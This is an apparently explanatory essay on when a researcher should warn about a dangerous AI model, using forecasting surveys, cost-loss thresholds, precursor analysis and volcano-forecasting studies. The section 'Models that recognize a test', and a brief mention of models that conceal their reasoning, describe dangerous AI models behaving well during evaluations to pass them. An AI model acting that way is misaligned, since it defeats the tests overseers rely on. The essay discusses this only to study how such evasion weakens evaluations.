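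Both of the tournament's medians summarize people's judgments, not measured frequencies. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. More than half of the experts dropped out. The wording of a question can also change the answers greatly. In a companion survey, members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5% when asked for percentages and 1 in 15 million when asked for odds. Wording may affect experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had run the same comparison on them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring as limits of expert surveys in general, and suggests that repeatedly surveying the same people can help separate real changes of mind from noise.

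The researcher would need to convert any such figure before using it. The tournament's forecasts were of the chance that any AI causes extinction by 2100, whereas her base rate is the share of models like hers that are dangerous. A single dangerous model could cause extinction by then even if nearly all models were harmless.

### Who underestimated AI progress

One way to choose between the two groups is to check their shorter-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both also underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting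 tournament?* reports that superforecasters underestimated it more. Language models scored far higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

Experts have sometimes predicted AI progress less accurately than forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests to predict AI test scores, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021. Forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Their predictions were too low, as they were again in the follow-up contest for 2023, but experts' predictions were even lower.

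The two groups have since moved closer on some questions, and on one their order has reversed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which both groups forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. Since the previous summer, both groups had also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts.

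Experts and superforecasters still disagree on some questions. METR (2025), a group that measures what AI models can do, worked with the institute to ask eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up so much that six years' worth would fit into two. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the experts gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%.

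The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, but their estimates of extinction risk could be more accurate, because people may keep control of AI even if it improves faster than expected. In a separate survey, the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225%, and at about 1% if they assumed that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Faster progress than they expected is therefore a reason to raise the 0.225% figure, but even the 1% figure is only about half the 2% threshold. The institute's account of the 2026 survey gives no estimate of extinction risk, so the size of the present gap is unclear.

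### Substitutes for a record of past catastrophes

Plotting an ROC curve requires a hit rate, which can only be calculated from real cases. Finley's hit rate could be calculated by counting how many of 51 tornadoes he had forecast. There have been no AI catastrophes, so the hit rate of a warning sign is zero divided by zero. Tests on apparently harmless models give only the false-alarm rate, and even that could be wrong if some of those models are dangerous in ways that nobody has noticed.

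A company that has made 100 releases without a catastrophe cannot conclude from that record alone that the next release's risk of catastrophe is below a 2% threshold. If each release of a model carried a 3% chance of catastrophe, 100 releases would still pass without one about 5% of the time. At 1% per release, this would happen 37% of the time.

Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so companies measure other things. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats the first version of Anthropic's safety framework as an attempt to measure this risk through a model's capabilities and test results. Kasirzadeh asks whether such a measure tracks the real risk and whether different evaluators would reach the same answer. Her main example of a weak measure is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Its success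 depends on the testers' skill and imagination, and they can try only a tiny share of the ways people will use the model. A company could also train some models to misbehave on purpose and count how many its tests catch. That would give a hit rate, but only for artificial dangers, which may be easier to detect than real ones.

Engineers estimate the chance of a disaster that has not happened by studying *precursors*, smaller events that could begin one. They multiply how often a precursor occurs by the probability that it leads to an accident. Paté-Cornell describes an airliner whose wing flaps and slats sometimes dropped on one side in flight because of maintenance errors. No plane had crashed, apparently because the drop had never happened at a critical moment. Her students calculated the chance of a drop during take-off, landing or bad weather, and the airline changed its maintenance procedure.

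The choice of precursor can change a risk estimate by a factor of three. Paté-Cornell's estimate for the space shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, 1 in 1,000 per flight, relied on the number of weakly bonded tiles that technicians had found. NASA thought the estimate was too high and hired a contractor to redo the work. The contractor instead counted tiles lost in flight. One had been lost in 68 flights, which gave a risk of 1 in 3,000. Then the shuttles lost two more tiles, which raised the contractor's estimate to about 1 in 1,000. Weak bonds were the better precursor because there were enough of them to support an estimate.

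People also fail to report many precursors. In Australia, anaesthetists sent anonymous reports of operating room problems to a database, including 80 of a disconnected breathing circuit. In Paté-Cornell's table, the frequency of such events is 7.2 per 10,000 operations, on the assumption that only 10% were reported. If the true share were 20%, the frequency would be half as high. A count of AI incidents, including those of 2026, would need a similar correction.

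For AI, the harder probability to estimate is that of a precursor leading to catastrophe. Engineers know how an aircraft flies with one flap down, but nobody has a comparable model of how a loss of control over AI would unfold. Near misses help a little. If people had stopped 20 incidents in time, with no catastrophe, the chance that the next such incident ends in catastrophe could still be as high as about 14%. Those 20 incidents are evidence both that something keeps going wrong and that the safeguards have worked so far, and counting only one of these lets a warner confirm what she already believed.

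Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to make up for the missing data with a mathematical model. He supposes that an AI system jumps from causing no serious damage to a harmful state when some measurable property passes a critical value. The probability of crossing that value would then give a rough estimate of the probability of extreme damage. The model contains no data, and Perrier leaves open what the property might be. His main theorem requires damage to grow without limit as the property approaches the critical value from above, but in his own worked example the damage is small just above that value and grows as the property moves further past it. In that case, the probability of crossing could greatly overstate the probability of catastrophe.

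That leaves expert judgment, which can only sometimes be checked. Before the biology trial, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the people without language models and 27% of those with them would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Forecasters had underestimated AI on written tests but overestimated beginners using it in a laboratory, so adjusting every expert estimate in the same direction would not correct both errors.

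### Signs that share a cause

Several signs of danger can look like stronger evidence than they are. In the opening example, one sign with a likelihood ratio of 8 raised the probability from 1% to 7.5%. Two independent signs of that strength would have a combined ratio of 64 and would raise the probability to 39%. But if both signs came from the same quirk in the model's training, so that one never appeared without the other, the probability would stay at 7.5%.

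Most cases are somewhere in between. The correct ratio for a second sign is the share of dangerous models that show it divided by the share of harmless models that show it, counting only models *that already show the first*. If those shares are 90% and 60%, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to about 11%. Paté-Cornell recommends this kind of analysis for intelligence work, where some reports are independent and others are not.

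Reports from several people need the same care. If two dozen employees are worried about the same set of test results, their reports are not two dozen independent pieces of evidence, though their agreement makes it less likely that they misread the results. Forecasts can also share a source. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four of them were 5%. If participants stayed close to that figure, their agreement partly reflects the list.

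A warner can also count evidence twice by using an up-to-date survey as her base rate. Suppose AI experts raise their estimates after reading about models that conceal their reasoning. If she starts from the experts' new estimate and then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio for concealed reasoning, she counts the discovery twice. She should either start from an estimate made before the discovery or accept the new one without further adjustment.

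### Models that recognize a test

Kasirzadeh points out that people may use a model in ways that differ from the tests, so it may behave differently after release. The difference could be systematic if a model recognizes tests and behaves better during them. A dangerous model that does this would pass, so the test's hit rate would be lower than its designers believe.

In the opening example, the test flagged 80% of dangerous models. With the running example's base rate of 5%, a clean result lowers the probability of danger to 1.2%, which is below the researcher's threshold of 2%, so she can stay silent. If half of the dangerous models recognize the test and behave well, the hit rate drops to 40%. A clean result then lowers the probability only to 3.4%, and she should warn even though the model passed. She should warn despite a clean result once more than about 19% of dangerous models recognize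 the test.

Testing more harmless models would not reveal this problem, because the problem affects only the hit rate. Repeating the same test would not help much either, since a model that recognized it once would probably do so again, and ten clean results would all have the same cause. A flag is still cause for concern, though its likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 4. Recognition could also raise the false-alarm rate, if a harmless model treats an obviously artificial situation as a game and breaks rules it would otherwise keep.

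### When the estimates straddle the threshold

A wide range of probabilities can still be enough to decide whether to warn. Suppose the researcher thinks the base rate is between 1% and 5%, the hit rate between 60% and 90%, and the false-alarm rate between 5% and 20%. After a flag, the least alarming combination gives a probability of 3% and the most alarming gives 49%. The whole range is above the 2% threshold, so she can warn without narrowing it.

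If the range straddles the threshold, she can still apply the expected-cost rule, provided she can decide how much weight to give each estimate. The expected cost of silence rises in proportion to the probability of catastrophe, so only the weighted average matters. If she trusts the tournament's experts (3%) and superforecasters (0.38%) equally, the average is 1.7%, and she should stay silent. She should warn if she gives the experts more than about 62% of the weight. For the later groups, with estimates of 20% and 0.12%, giving the worried group less than 10% of the weight is enough to justify a warning.

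Her result also depends on how she averages the two estimates. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Some forecasters prefer to multiply the two odds and take the square root, which gives 1.7%. The ordinary average suits someone who thinks that one group is right but does not know which. The other method makes more sense if both groups are making noisy estimates of the same quantity. The first description seems closer to the truth, since four months of argument moved neither group much.

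People who will not put weights on the groups can instead compare the largest loss that each choice risks. With a range from 0.38% to 3% and the costs of the running example, a warning could cost up to 16 units more than silence, and silence up to 10 units more than a warning, so silence is the safer choice. With a range from 0.12% to 20%, the figures are 19 and 180, so a warning is safer. A stricter rule is to act on the highest estimate in the range. This would mean warning in both cases, but it lets whoever gives the highest estimate decide for everyone.

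Kasirzadeh argues for this kind of caution. Until better tests exist, she would have companies put a model in a stricter safety category even when its estimated risk is below the usual limit for that category, and would require developers to prove that the model is safe. A warner who copies this approach should check that she isn't counting the same harm twice. The running example's threshold is as low as 2% because a missed catastrophe costs 1,000 units, so the severity of a catastrophe is not a reason to lower it further. A better reason for a margin would be evidence that the warner's estimates tend to be too low, for example because some dangerous models can recognize the test.

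Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide anything alone. They recommend that companies use such estimates to help choose limits on what their models can do, and then rely mainly on those limits, which are easier to check. Similarly, the researcher could work out which test results would put most of her range above 2% and agree on them with her colleagues before the next test. If her range still straddles the threshold afterwards, she should look for the estimate that causes this. She can use her own tests to improve a doubtful estimate of the false-alarm rate, but not to settle a dispute about the base rate, so her range may still straddle the threshold after she collects more of the same evidence.

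## Putting figures on a false alarm and a missed warning

The running example uses invented costs of 20 units for a false alarm and 1,000 for an unwarned catastrophe. A real warner has to replace these with her own estimates. She can work in dollars, lives or days of lost work, as long as she uses the same unit for both. If she overestimates both by a factor of ten, their ratio and her threshold stay the same.

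The costs of a false alarm include the response itself, the other work people neglect, the fear they feel and any delay in the benefits of AI. A false alarm can also make people slower to believe the next warning.

### The action people take

The cost of an evacuation is roughly the number of people who leave, multiplied by the days they stay away and by what each person loses per day. Suppose 50,000 people leave for 100 days and each loses $30 a day in wages and lodging costs. The evacuation would cost $150 million, or $15 million if the authorities could end it after ten days.

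In 1976 the authorities in Guadeloupe evacuated people living around the volcano La Soufrière, but the major eruption they feared never came. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, report that people later judged the evacuation justified. (They place it in Saint Vincent, which has a volcano of the same name, but the study they cite is about the one in Guadeloupe.) Evacuees lose just as much when there were good reasons to evacuate, so a warner should count the full cost of a false alarm even if she expects everyone to forgive her for it.

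A warning with no end date can cost much more than its issuer expected. Mount Agung in Bali killed more than 1,100 people in 1963. PreventionWeb's *The costs of waiting for a volcano to erupt* reports that more than four months into a later alert, people were still going home and fleeing again, though no life-threatening eruption had occurred. It adds that a false warning can do more economic damage than the eruption would have, but that this damage is small compared with the value of saving thousands of lives.

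An alert can be costly even without an evacuation. Another PreventionWeb article describes short-term effects of volcano alerts on house prices and business in three regions, with the worst effects around California's Long Valley Caldera in 1982–83 and 1991–97. Counting the whole fall in house prices as a loss would overstate the cost, because buyers gain much of what sellers lose. Some of the fall may also reflect a real danger that buyers had not known about.

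The AI researcher should estimate the cost of what her audience will do, which may differ from what she asks for. If she asks for two more weeks of tests and her managers would respond by cancelling the release, she should estimate the cost of the cancellation. She can ask them beforehand what they would do, or look at how the company reacted to earlier reports.

### Work diverted from other problems

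Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 papers on the subject, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report the critics' view that the debate uses up money, research and regulators' time that should go to problems such as the market power of large technology companies and the use of AI in policing vulnerable groups.

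*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated AI's capabilities and, in the later experiments, also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

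The items about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capacity for present harm by 0.18 points. People rated present harms as more likely than extinction whatever they had read.

The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading a few headlines about extinction therefore seems unlikely to reduce concern about present harms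 by much, though a small reduction remains possible.

These experiments measured opinions just after people had read five short items. A warning could take time from other work even if nobody's opinion of that work changed, because legislatures have limited days for hearings and safety teams have limited staff. To estimate this cost, the researcher could ask which projects would stop, for how long, and what they would have achieved. If three people leave a project on AI fraud for a month, the cost is the fraud they would have prevented, less anything useful they achieve in their new task. If the warning brings in new money and staff, the cost could be close to zero.

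### Fear and panic

Disaster researchers have generally found that mass panic is rare. People who receive a warning more often look for confirmation, contact their families or carry on as before. But most of this research concerns dangers such as fires, floods and storms, where people can leave or take shelter. These findings may not apply to a warning about AI, because there may be nothing the public can do in response.

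People may stop paying attention to warnings. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Such inattention would reduce both the fear caused by a false alarm and the usefulness of a true warning.

The harm from fear depends on how many people hear the warning, what share of them suffer from it and for how long. If a public alarm reaches 10 million people and one in a thousand loses two days of work through worry, the loss is 20,000 working days, not counting the distress itself. A report to five managers would cause almost no such harm. The researcher should therefore add a large amount for fear only if she plans to go public, and even then she should not assume mass panic.

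### Delayed benefits

When a company delays a useful model, users lose only the difference in value between that model and the best alternative, because they can keep using the old model or a competitor's. If that difference is 144 units a year, a month's delay loses them 12 units. The company might try to estimate the difference from what customers pay for upgrades, though this would miss benefits to people who are not customers.

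Delaying some benefits by a month does little harm, but others are lost for good. If a model would help doctors treat a deadly disease, some patients it could have saved will die during the delay. The warner should give those deaths the same value per life as deaths in a catastrophe.

Koessler and colleagues point out that the benefits of a general-purpose technology are hard to weigh against its harms. They cite Google's 2018 promise to proceed despite a material risk of harm only where it believes the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". They note that this limit is very vague. It includes no method for measuring the benefits or the risks.

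The next table splits the running example's 20 units into invented parts. It assumes that acting on the warning would prevent the entire 1,000-unit loss, however long the delay.

| | Extra tests, no delay | One-month delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Diverted work | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delayed benefits | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| Total cost of a false alarm | 8 | 20 | 44 |
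| Warning threshold | 0.8% | 2% | 4.4% |

Here the researcher would gain much more from knowing how long the delay would last than from a better estimate of fear. She should also check how much of the loss the cheaper action, extra tests without a delay, would prevent. If it would prevent only a quarter, its threshold is 8/250, or 3.2%, which is higher than the threshold for a one-month delay.

Strictly speaking, delayed benefits are a cost only if the model is harmless, because a model that would cause a catastrophe has no such benefits. Removing those 12 units from the cost of a correct warning lowers the threshold for a one-month delay from 2% to 1.98%, a difference she can ignore when the stakes are this large.

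A false alarm may harm different people from those a true alarm would save. Ardid and colleagues give the example of Whakaari, a volcanic island in New Zealand, where tour operators and their customers bear most of the cost of a closure, while visitors, guides and rescue services suffer if nobody closes the island before an eruption. An AI company similarly loses revenue from a delay, but most victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders. If the researcher counts only the company's costs and losses, her threshold may be much too high for everyone else.

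### What a missed warning costs

The cost of a missed warning is the loss that a timely warning would have prevented, which can be much smaller than the total loss from the disaster. The 2010 eruption of Merapi in Indonesia killed more than 350 people, but the evacuation of 400,000 people saved an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 lives. If volcanologists had missed the eruption, the cost would have been those lives. It would not have included buildings that ash and mudflows would have destroyed even with a warning.

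The warner must subtract the unavoidable part of the loss only once. If a warning could prevent only a tenth of the 1,000-unit loss, the threshold C/(eL) is 20%, whether she sets L to 1,000 and e to 0.1 or L to 100 and e to 1. If she sets L to 100 and e to 0.1, she gets a threshold of 200%, which no probability can reach, so she would never warn.

She also has to say what would happen if she stayed silent. If the company's own monitoring would reveal the problem a week later, her silence adds only the harm that people could have prevented by acting during that week.

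The threshold also depends on the value assigned to a life. Ardid and colleagues cite official figures of $2.7 million in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States. An eruption at Whakaari in December 2019 killed 22 people, a loss of about $59 million at the first value and $275 million at the second. If closing the island would have saved them all, the choice of value alone changes the threshold by a factor of more than four. A false alarm may also lead to deaths, for example by delaying a medical tool, and then a higher value raises both costs in the ratio.

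### Eruption forecasts at five volcanoes

The August 2026 study by Ardid and colleagues applies these costs to real forecasts. A machine-learning model reads vibrations in the ground and produces a score between 0 and 1 every ten minutes, with a higher score meaning that an eruption within 48 hours is more likely. The researchers ran it on past records that they had kept out of its training. For each possible threshold, they counted an alarm as false if no eruption followed within 48 hours, and then calculated:

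*share of loss saved = 1 − (cost of false alarms + loss from missed eruptions)/(loss without forecasts)*

A value of 1 means that the forecasts prevent all avoidable losses with no false alarms. A value below 0 means that they are worse than having no forecasts. The calculation counts only losses that a warning could prevent, and it assumes that people act on every warning and that an evacuation prevents every death.

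The next table gives the assumed costs, in millions of US dollars, and the results. The ratio in the fourth column is the second column divided by the third.

| Volcano | False alarm | Missed eruption | Cost-loss ratio | Threshold on score | Share of loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whakaari, New Zealand | 0.5 | 20 | 2.5% | 0.60 | 36% |
| Ontake, Japan | 1 | 400 | 0.25% | 0.80 | 90% |
| Ruapehu, New Zealand | 0.5 | 75 | 0.7% | 0.80 | 46% |
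| Copahue, Chile and Argentina | 0.5 | 30 | 1.7% | 0.60 | 40% |
| Bezymianny, Russia | 1 | 250 | 0.4% | 0.88 | 38% |

The result for Ontake is easy to reproduce. The 2014 eruption killed 63 people, and the study puts the loss at $400 million. The forecasts would have predicted it but also given 40 false alarms. At $1 million each, the false alarms would have cost $40 million, a tenth of the loss, leaving a saving of 90%.

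That figure depends heavily on the choice of period. The record covers about two years, 2013 and 2014, and contains one very deadly eruption. At the same rate, 20 years would bring about 400 false alarms, costing $400 million. The forecasts would then save money only if such an eruption came more often than once in 20 years. Ardid and colleagues acknowledge that the test involved a single eruption.

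Ruapehu had two minor eruptions during the period, and neither hurt anyone. The 46% saving comes from scenarios in which the volcano erupts while the ski fields are full. Towards the end of the record, the accumulated cost of the false alarms exceeded the cost of never acting. Ardid and colleagues attribute this to a long run without a serious event, and they warn against treating such a run as proof of safety.

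How much eruption forecasts would save at Whakaari depends on whether the cost of a false alarm is counted per alarm or per day. The study gives it as half a million US dollars per false alarm in one place and half a million New Zealand dollars per day in another. In Hindustan Times' *Earlier volcano warnings could mean more false alarms*, an article by the researchers, the forecaster predicts four of the island's five eruptions and gives about 15 days of false alarms a year. At half a million US dollars a day, those false alarms would cost $75 million over ten years. Missing all five eruptions, at $20 million each, would cost $100 million. With the forecasts, one missed eruption and the false alarms would cost $95 million, a saving of only 5%.

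The loss per eruption is also uncertain. In one part of the study, only a fifth of missed eruptions cause the $20 million loss, which would lower the average to $4 million if the others cost nothing. Elsewhere, the study reports that its best threshold for one model saves $220 million, or 55% of the avoidable loss. That implies a total loss of $400 million without forecasts, or $80 million per eruption. The study's finding that forecasts are usually worthwhile across a wide range of costs supports them better than any of the exact percentages.

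### Why the best score was 0.89

For a model trained only on Whakaari's own eruptions, the best threshold was a score of 0.89. The cost-loss ratio is 2.5%, or 12.5% if the average missed eruption costs $4 million. If the score were the probability of an eruption, the cost-loss rule would be badly wrong, because the island's managers would have to be 89% sure before closing it, even though missing an eruption costs far more than a closure.

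The score is the share of the model's many decision trees that classify the latest vibrations as looking like those before an eruption. It is not a probability, although Ardid and colleagues call the threshold a "forecast eruption probability" in the 2026 study. Their earlier account of the method, *Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025), describes the output as a "non-probability value".

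The scores run high because the researchers trained the trees on data in which half of all periods came just before an eruption. The full data contained about 164 such periods and more than 50,000 others, but the researchers randomly discarded most of the others until the two groups were the same size.

Bayes' rule can roughly undo this. Suppose the score would be an accurate probability if half of all periods came before an eruption. A score of 0.89 then means a likelihood ratio of 0.89/0.11, or about 8. Whakaari had five eruptions in about ten years, so about 0.27% of that time fell in the 48 hours before an eruption. Multiplying the corresponding odds by 8 gives a probability of about 2.2%, close to the cost-loss ratio of 2.5%.

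The close match is partly luck. For a second model, trained on other volcanoes, the best threshold at Whakaari was 0.62, which the same correction turns into only 0.4%. The costs were the same for both models, so if both scores had been calibrated probabilities, the two best thresholds should have been about equal. The correction is evidently only a rough guide to the true probability.

A more direct check is to count how often eruptions followed a given score. An earlier Whakaari forecaster produced a score of 0.85 on 203 occasions in its test record, and an eruption followed within 48 hours on 11 of them. That is 5.4%, far below the 85% expected if the score were a probability. The 5.4% is itself uncertain, because the forecaster gave a new score every ten minutes and several of the 11 could belong to the same eruption.

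The AI researcher could make the same mistake with a test that her company has trained on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless models. If 5% of real models are dangerous, her 2% threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.28. If only one in a thousand is dangerous, it corresponds to a score of about 0.95. Both figures assume the score is accurate for the half-and-half group. In both cases, a model at the threshold has a 2% chance of being dangerous, even though a score of 0.95 looks like near certainty.

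Ardid and colleagues recommend that volcano observatories start with a threshold of about 0.65 to 0.70, because thresholds in that range remain worthwhile under many cost assumptions. That advice applies only to scores from models like theirs. The best threshold is also known only in hindsight, and five eruptions are a small sample for choosing it.

### When the stakes have no limit

Some people argue that extinction is so bad that any chance of it justifies a warning. The formula seems to support this, because the threshold approaches zero as the loss L grows without limit. With a false alarm set at 20 units and full protection, the threshold is 2% for a loss of 1,000 units, 0.002% for a loss of a million, and 2 in 100 million for a loss of a billion.

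A threshold of zero would make the researcher's tests pointless. No test can reduce the probability of danger to exactly zero, so she would have to warn about every model, even those that passed every test. She would also have to warn about any danger to humanity that she could not rule out. The argument for a zero threshold resembles Pascal's wager, in which a possible infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists.

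Even a finite value on extinction gives a very low threshold for warning. At the American figure of $12.5 million per life, eight billion lives are worth $100 quadrillion, without counting future generations. If a false alarm costs $1 billion and a warning would prevent the whole loss, the threshold is a probability of 1 in 100 million. It would return to 2% only if a false alarm cost more than the world produces in ten years.

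A single warning is very unlikely to prevent the whole loss, though. If it would prevent only a millionth of that loss, the threshold in this example rises from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100. There is some reason to expect public warnings to have a small effect. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. But they studied the general public, and a company's board or a regulator might react quite differently to a warning about extinction.

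A warning's low chance of success answers the argument only if the fraction of the loss that a warning can prevent shrinks as fast as the stakes grow. A fixed fraction of an unlimited loss, even a millionth, is still unlimited.

A better reply is that acting on a false alarm could also lead to catastrophe. A careful company might pause and let a careless rival take the lead, or a delay might hold back an AI system that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Let q be the probability that acting on the warning causes a loss as large as L. Warning then saves peL on average and costs C + qL, so the rule becomes:

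*warn when p > C/(eL) + q/e*

As L grows, the first term approaches zero but the second stays the same. If acting on the warning prevents a tenth of the loss and q is 1 in 1,000, the threshold never falls below 1%, however bad extinction is. The researcher must then compare two small probabilities, and she may have little evidence about either. Anyone who opposes a pause for this reason should also have to estimate q and defend the estimate.

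Another reply is to put a ceiling on how bad any outcome can be. Economists call this a bounded utility, where *utility* is a number that expresses how good or bad an outcome is for the person deciding. With a ceiling of 1,000 units on L, the threshold in the running example cannot fall below 2%. But the ceiling means that once a disaster is bad enough, further deaths hardly count. Many people would find that unacceptable, and any particular ceiling is hard to justify without first deciding what the threshold should be.

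The probability may also fall as the claimed stakes rise. If each tenfold increase in the predicted loss makes the prediction twenty times less likely to be true, the expected loss halves at each step, and the largest claims matter least. Probabilities may not behave this way, but the possibility that they do is a reason to ask for separate evidence of a disaster's probability and size. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI depends on companies, infrastructure and institutions, since those conditions must exist before any such outcome can occur. Even if the researcher fears extinction, she can use that advice by listing the steps from the fault in her model to the disaster and estimating the probability of each.

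Even someone who accepts that the stakes are unlimited has to choose which warning to give. If only the probability of extinction matters, the best action is the one that lowers it most. A public alarm might lower it less than a private report to the engineers who can fix the model, and the size of the stakes doesn't determine which works better.

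## Adjusting the threshold for lost credibility

A false alarm can also make people less likely to heed later warnings. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the American town of Carnation, where residents have repeatedly heard an evacuation alarm. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited, but nobody joined him. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision.

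False alarms can make people less likely to act on later warnings, which is called the *cry-wolf effect*. If the effect is strong, a warner has a reason to raise her threshold so that she gives fewer false alarms.

A low compliance rate alone is not a reason to change the threshold. Let q be the compliance rate, and suppose the warner cannot change it. If she warns, people act with probability q and incur C. If they don't act, they face an expected loss of pL. Her warning therefore saves q(pL − C) on average, which is positive whenever p is above C/L, for any q above zero. If people ignore half of her warnings, the warnings are worth half as much, but her threshold is still C/L.

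The exception is a cost that people bear even if nobody acts, such as fear. Suppose that fear accounts for 1 of the 20 units in the running example. If only a tenth of warnings lead to action, the threshold rises from 2% to 2.9%, because ten warnings cause fear for every one that leads to action.

### When compliance depends on the threshold

Roulston and Smith work out what happens when a lower threshold makes people less willing to act. They assume that

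*q = w^λ*

where w is the warning threshold and λ (lambda) measures how intolerant the audience is of false alarms. If λ is 0, everybody always complies. If λ is 1, a warner with a threshold of 20% gets 20% compliance. The same threshold gets 72% compliance if λ is 0.2 and less than 1% if λ is 3. Unless λ is 0, only a warner who waits for certainty gets full compliance.

The best threshold also depends on how often the warner arrives at each probability. The simplest assumption is that her probabilities are calibrated and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally common. Write c for the cost-loss ratio C/L. The average cost, as a fraction of L, is then

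*J = 1/2 + qc(1 − w) − q(1 − w²)/2*

The first term is the average loss if she never warns. The second is the cost of acting on the warnings that people heed, and the third is the loss that their action prevents. If λ is 1, q equals w, and the formula becomes

*J = 1/2 + cw(1 − w) − w(1 − w²)/2*

The cost is lowest where a small change in w makes no difference to J. Setting the derivative to zero gives

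*c − 2cw − 1/2 + 3w²/2 = 0*

This is a quadratic equation in w, and the solution that minimizes the cost is

*w = (2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3))/3*

As c approaches zero, w approaches 1/√3, or about 58%. With the running example's cost-loss ratio of 2%, the best threshold is also about 58%, nearly thirty times the simple rule's threshold. At a threshold of 2%, only 2% of the audience would act, and the average cost would be 490 units, hardly better than the 500 units that result from never warning. At a threshold of 58%, the average cost falls to 312 units.

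Roulston and Smith point out that the UK Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather. They suggest that imperfect compliance could justify this threshold, which otherwise looks far too high for storms that cost much more than the precautions against them.

With a more tolerant audience, the threshold needs less adjustment, but adjusting it can reduce expected cost by more. For a cost-loss ratio of 1% and a λ of about 0.2, Roulston and Smith find that the best threshold is about 30%, and that using it instead of 1% cuts the expected cost by more than half. Under their formula, the higher threshold raises compliance from 40% to 79%. The reduction in expected cost shrinks as precautions become more expensive, to at most about 30% for a cost-loss ratio of 10% and a small amount for a ratio of 50%.

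### Why the adjustment saves little when dangers are rare

Those large savings depend on the warner often being nearly certain. For rare events, Roulston and Smith use an exponential distribution, in which probabilities become less common as they get higher. They find that, with this distribution, raising the threshold saves less than 5% if the audience is quite intolerant of false alarms. Such an audience responds only to almost certain forecasts, which the warner rarely has.

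The same is true of the running example. Suppose the AI researcher's probabilities follow an exponential distribution with an average of 5%, the base rate. The next table gives the average cost per model, in units. This cost would be 50 units if she never warned.

| λ | Compliance at a 2% threshold | Best threshold | Compliance at the best threshold | Cost at a 2% threshold | Cost at the best threshold | Saving |
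|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2% | 100% | 16.5 | 16.5 | none |
| 0.2 | 46% | 3.8% | 52% | 34.7 | 33.5 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 5.8% | 24% | 45.3 | 43.4 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 2% | 8.7% | 9% | 49.3 | 48.2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | almost none | 19% | 0.7% | 50.0 | 50.0 | under 0.1% |

The saving stays below 5% for every value of λ. With a λ of 0.2, she loses about 18 units per model to poor compliance, and the best threshold recovers only 1.2 of them. She would gain far more by making people more likely to act at a given threshold, for example by warning someone who trusts her.

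People often advise those who fear a catastrophe to save their credibility for the real danger. In this model, lost credibility is indeed a reason to raise the threshold. With a λ of 0.2, the researcher should nearly double her threshold, which means warning about 47% of models instead of 67%. But she gains little by doing so, and she could lose a great deal by raising it too far. If she used the figure of 58% from the uniform case, she would warn about roughly one model in 100,000.

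The advice assumes that a day will come when she is nearly sure and still has time to act. Some dangers do become that clear in time, and for those a warner with a good reputation can do much more than one without. If the evidence about AI never becomes that clear before a catastrophe, a person who waits until she is nearly sure will warn too late.

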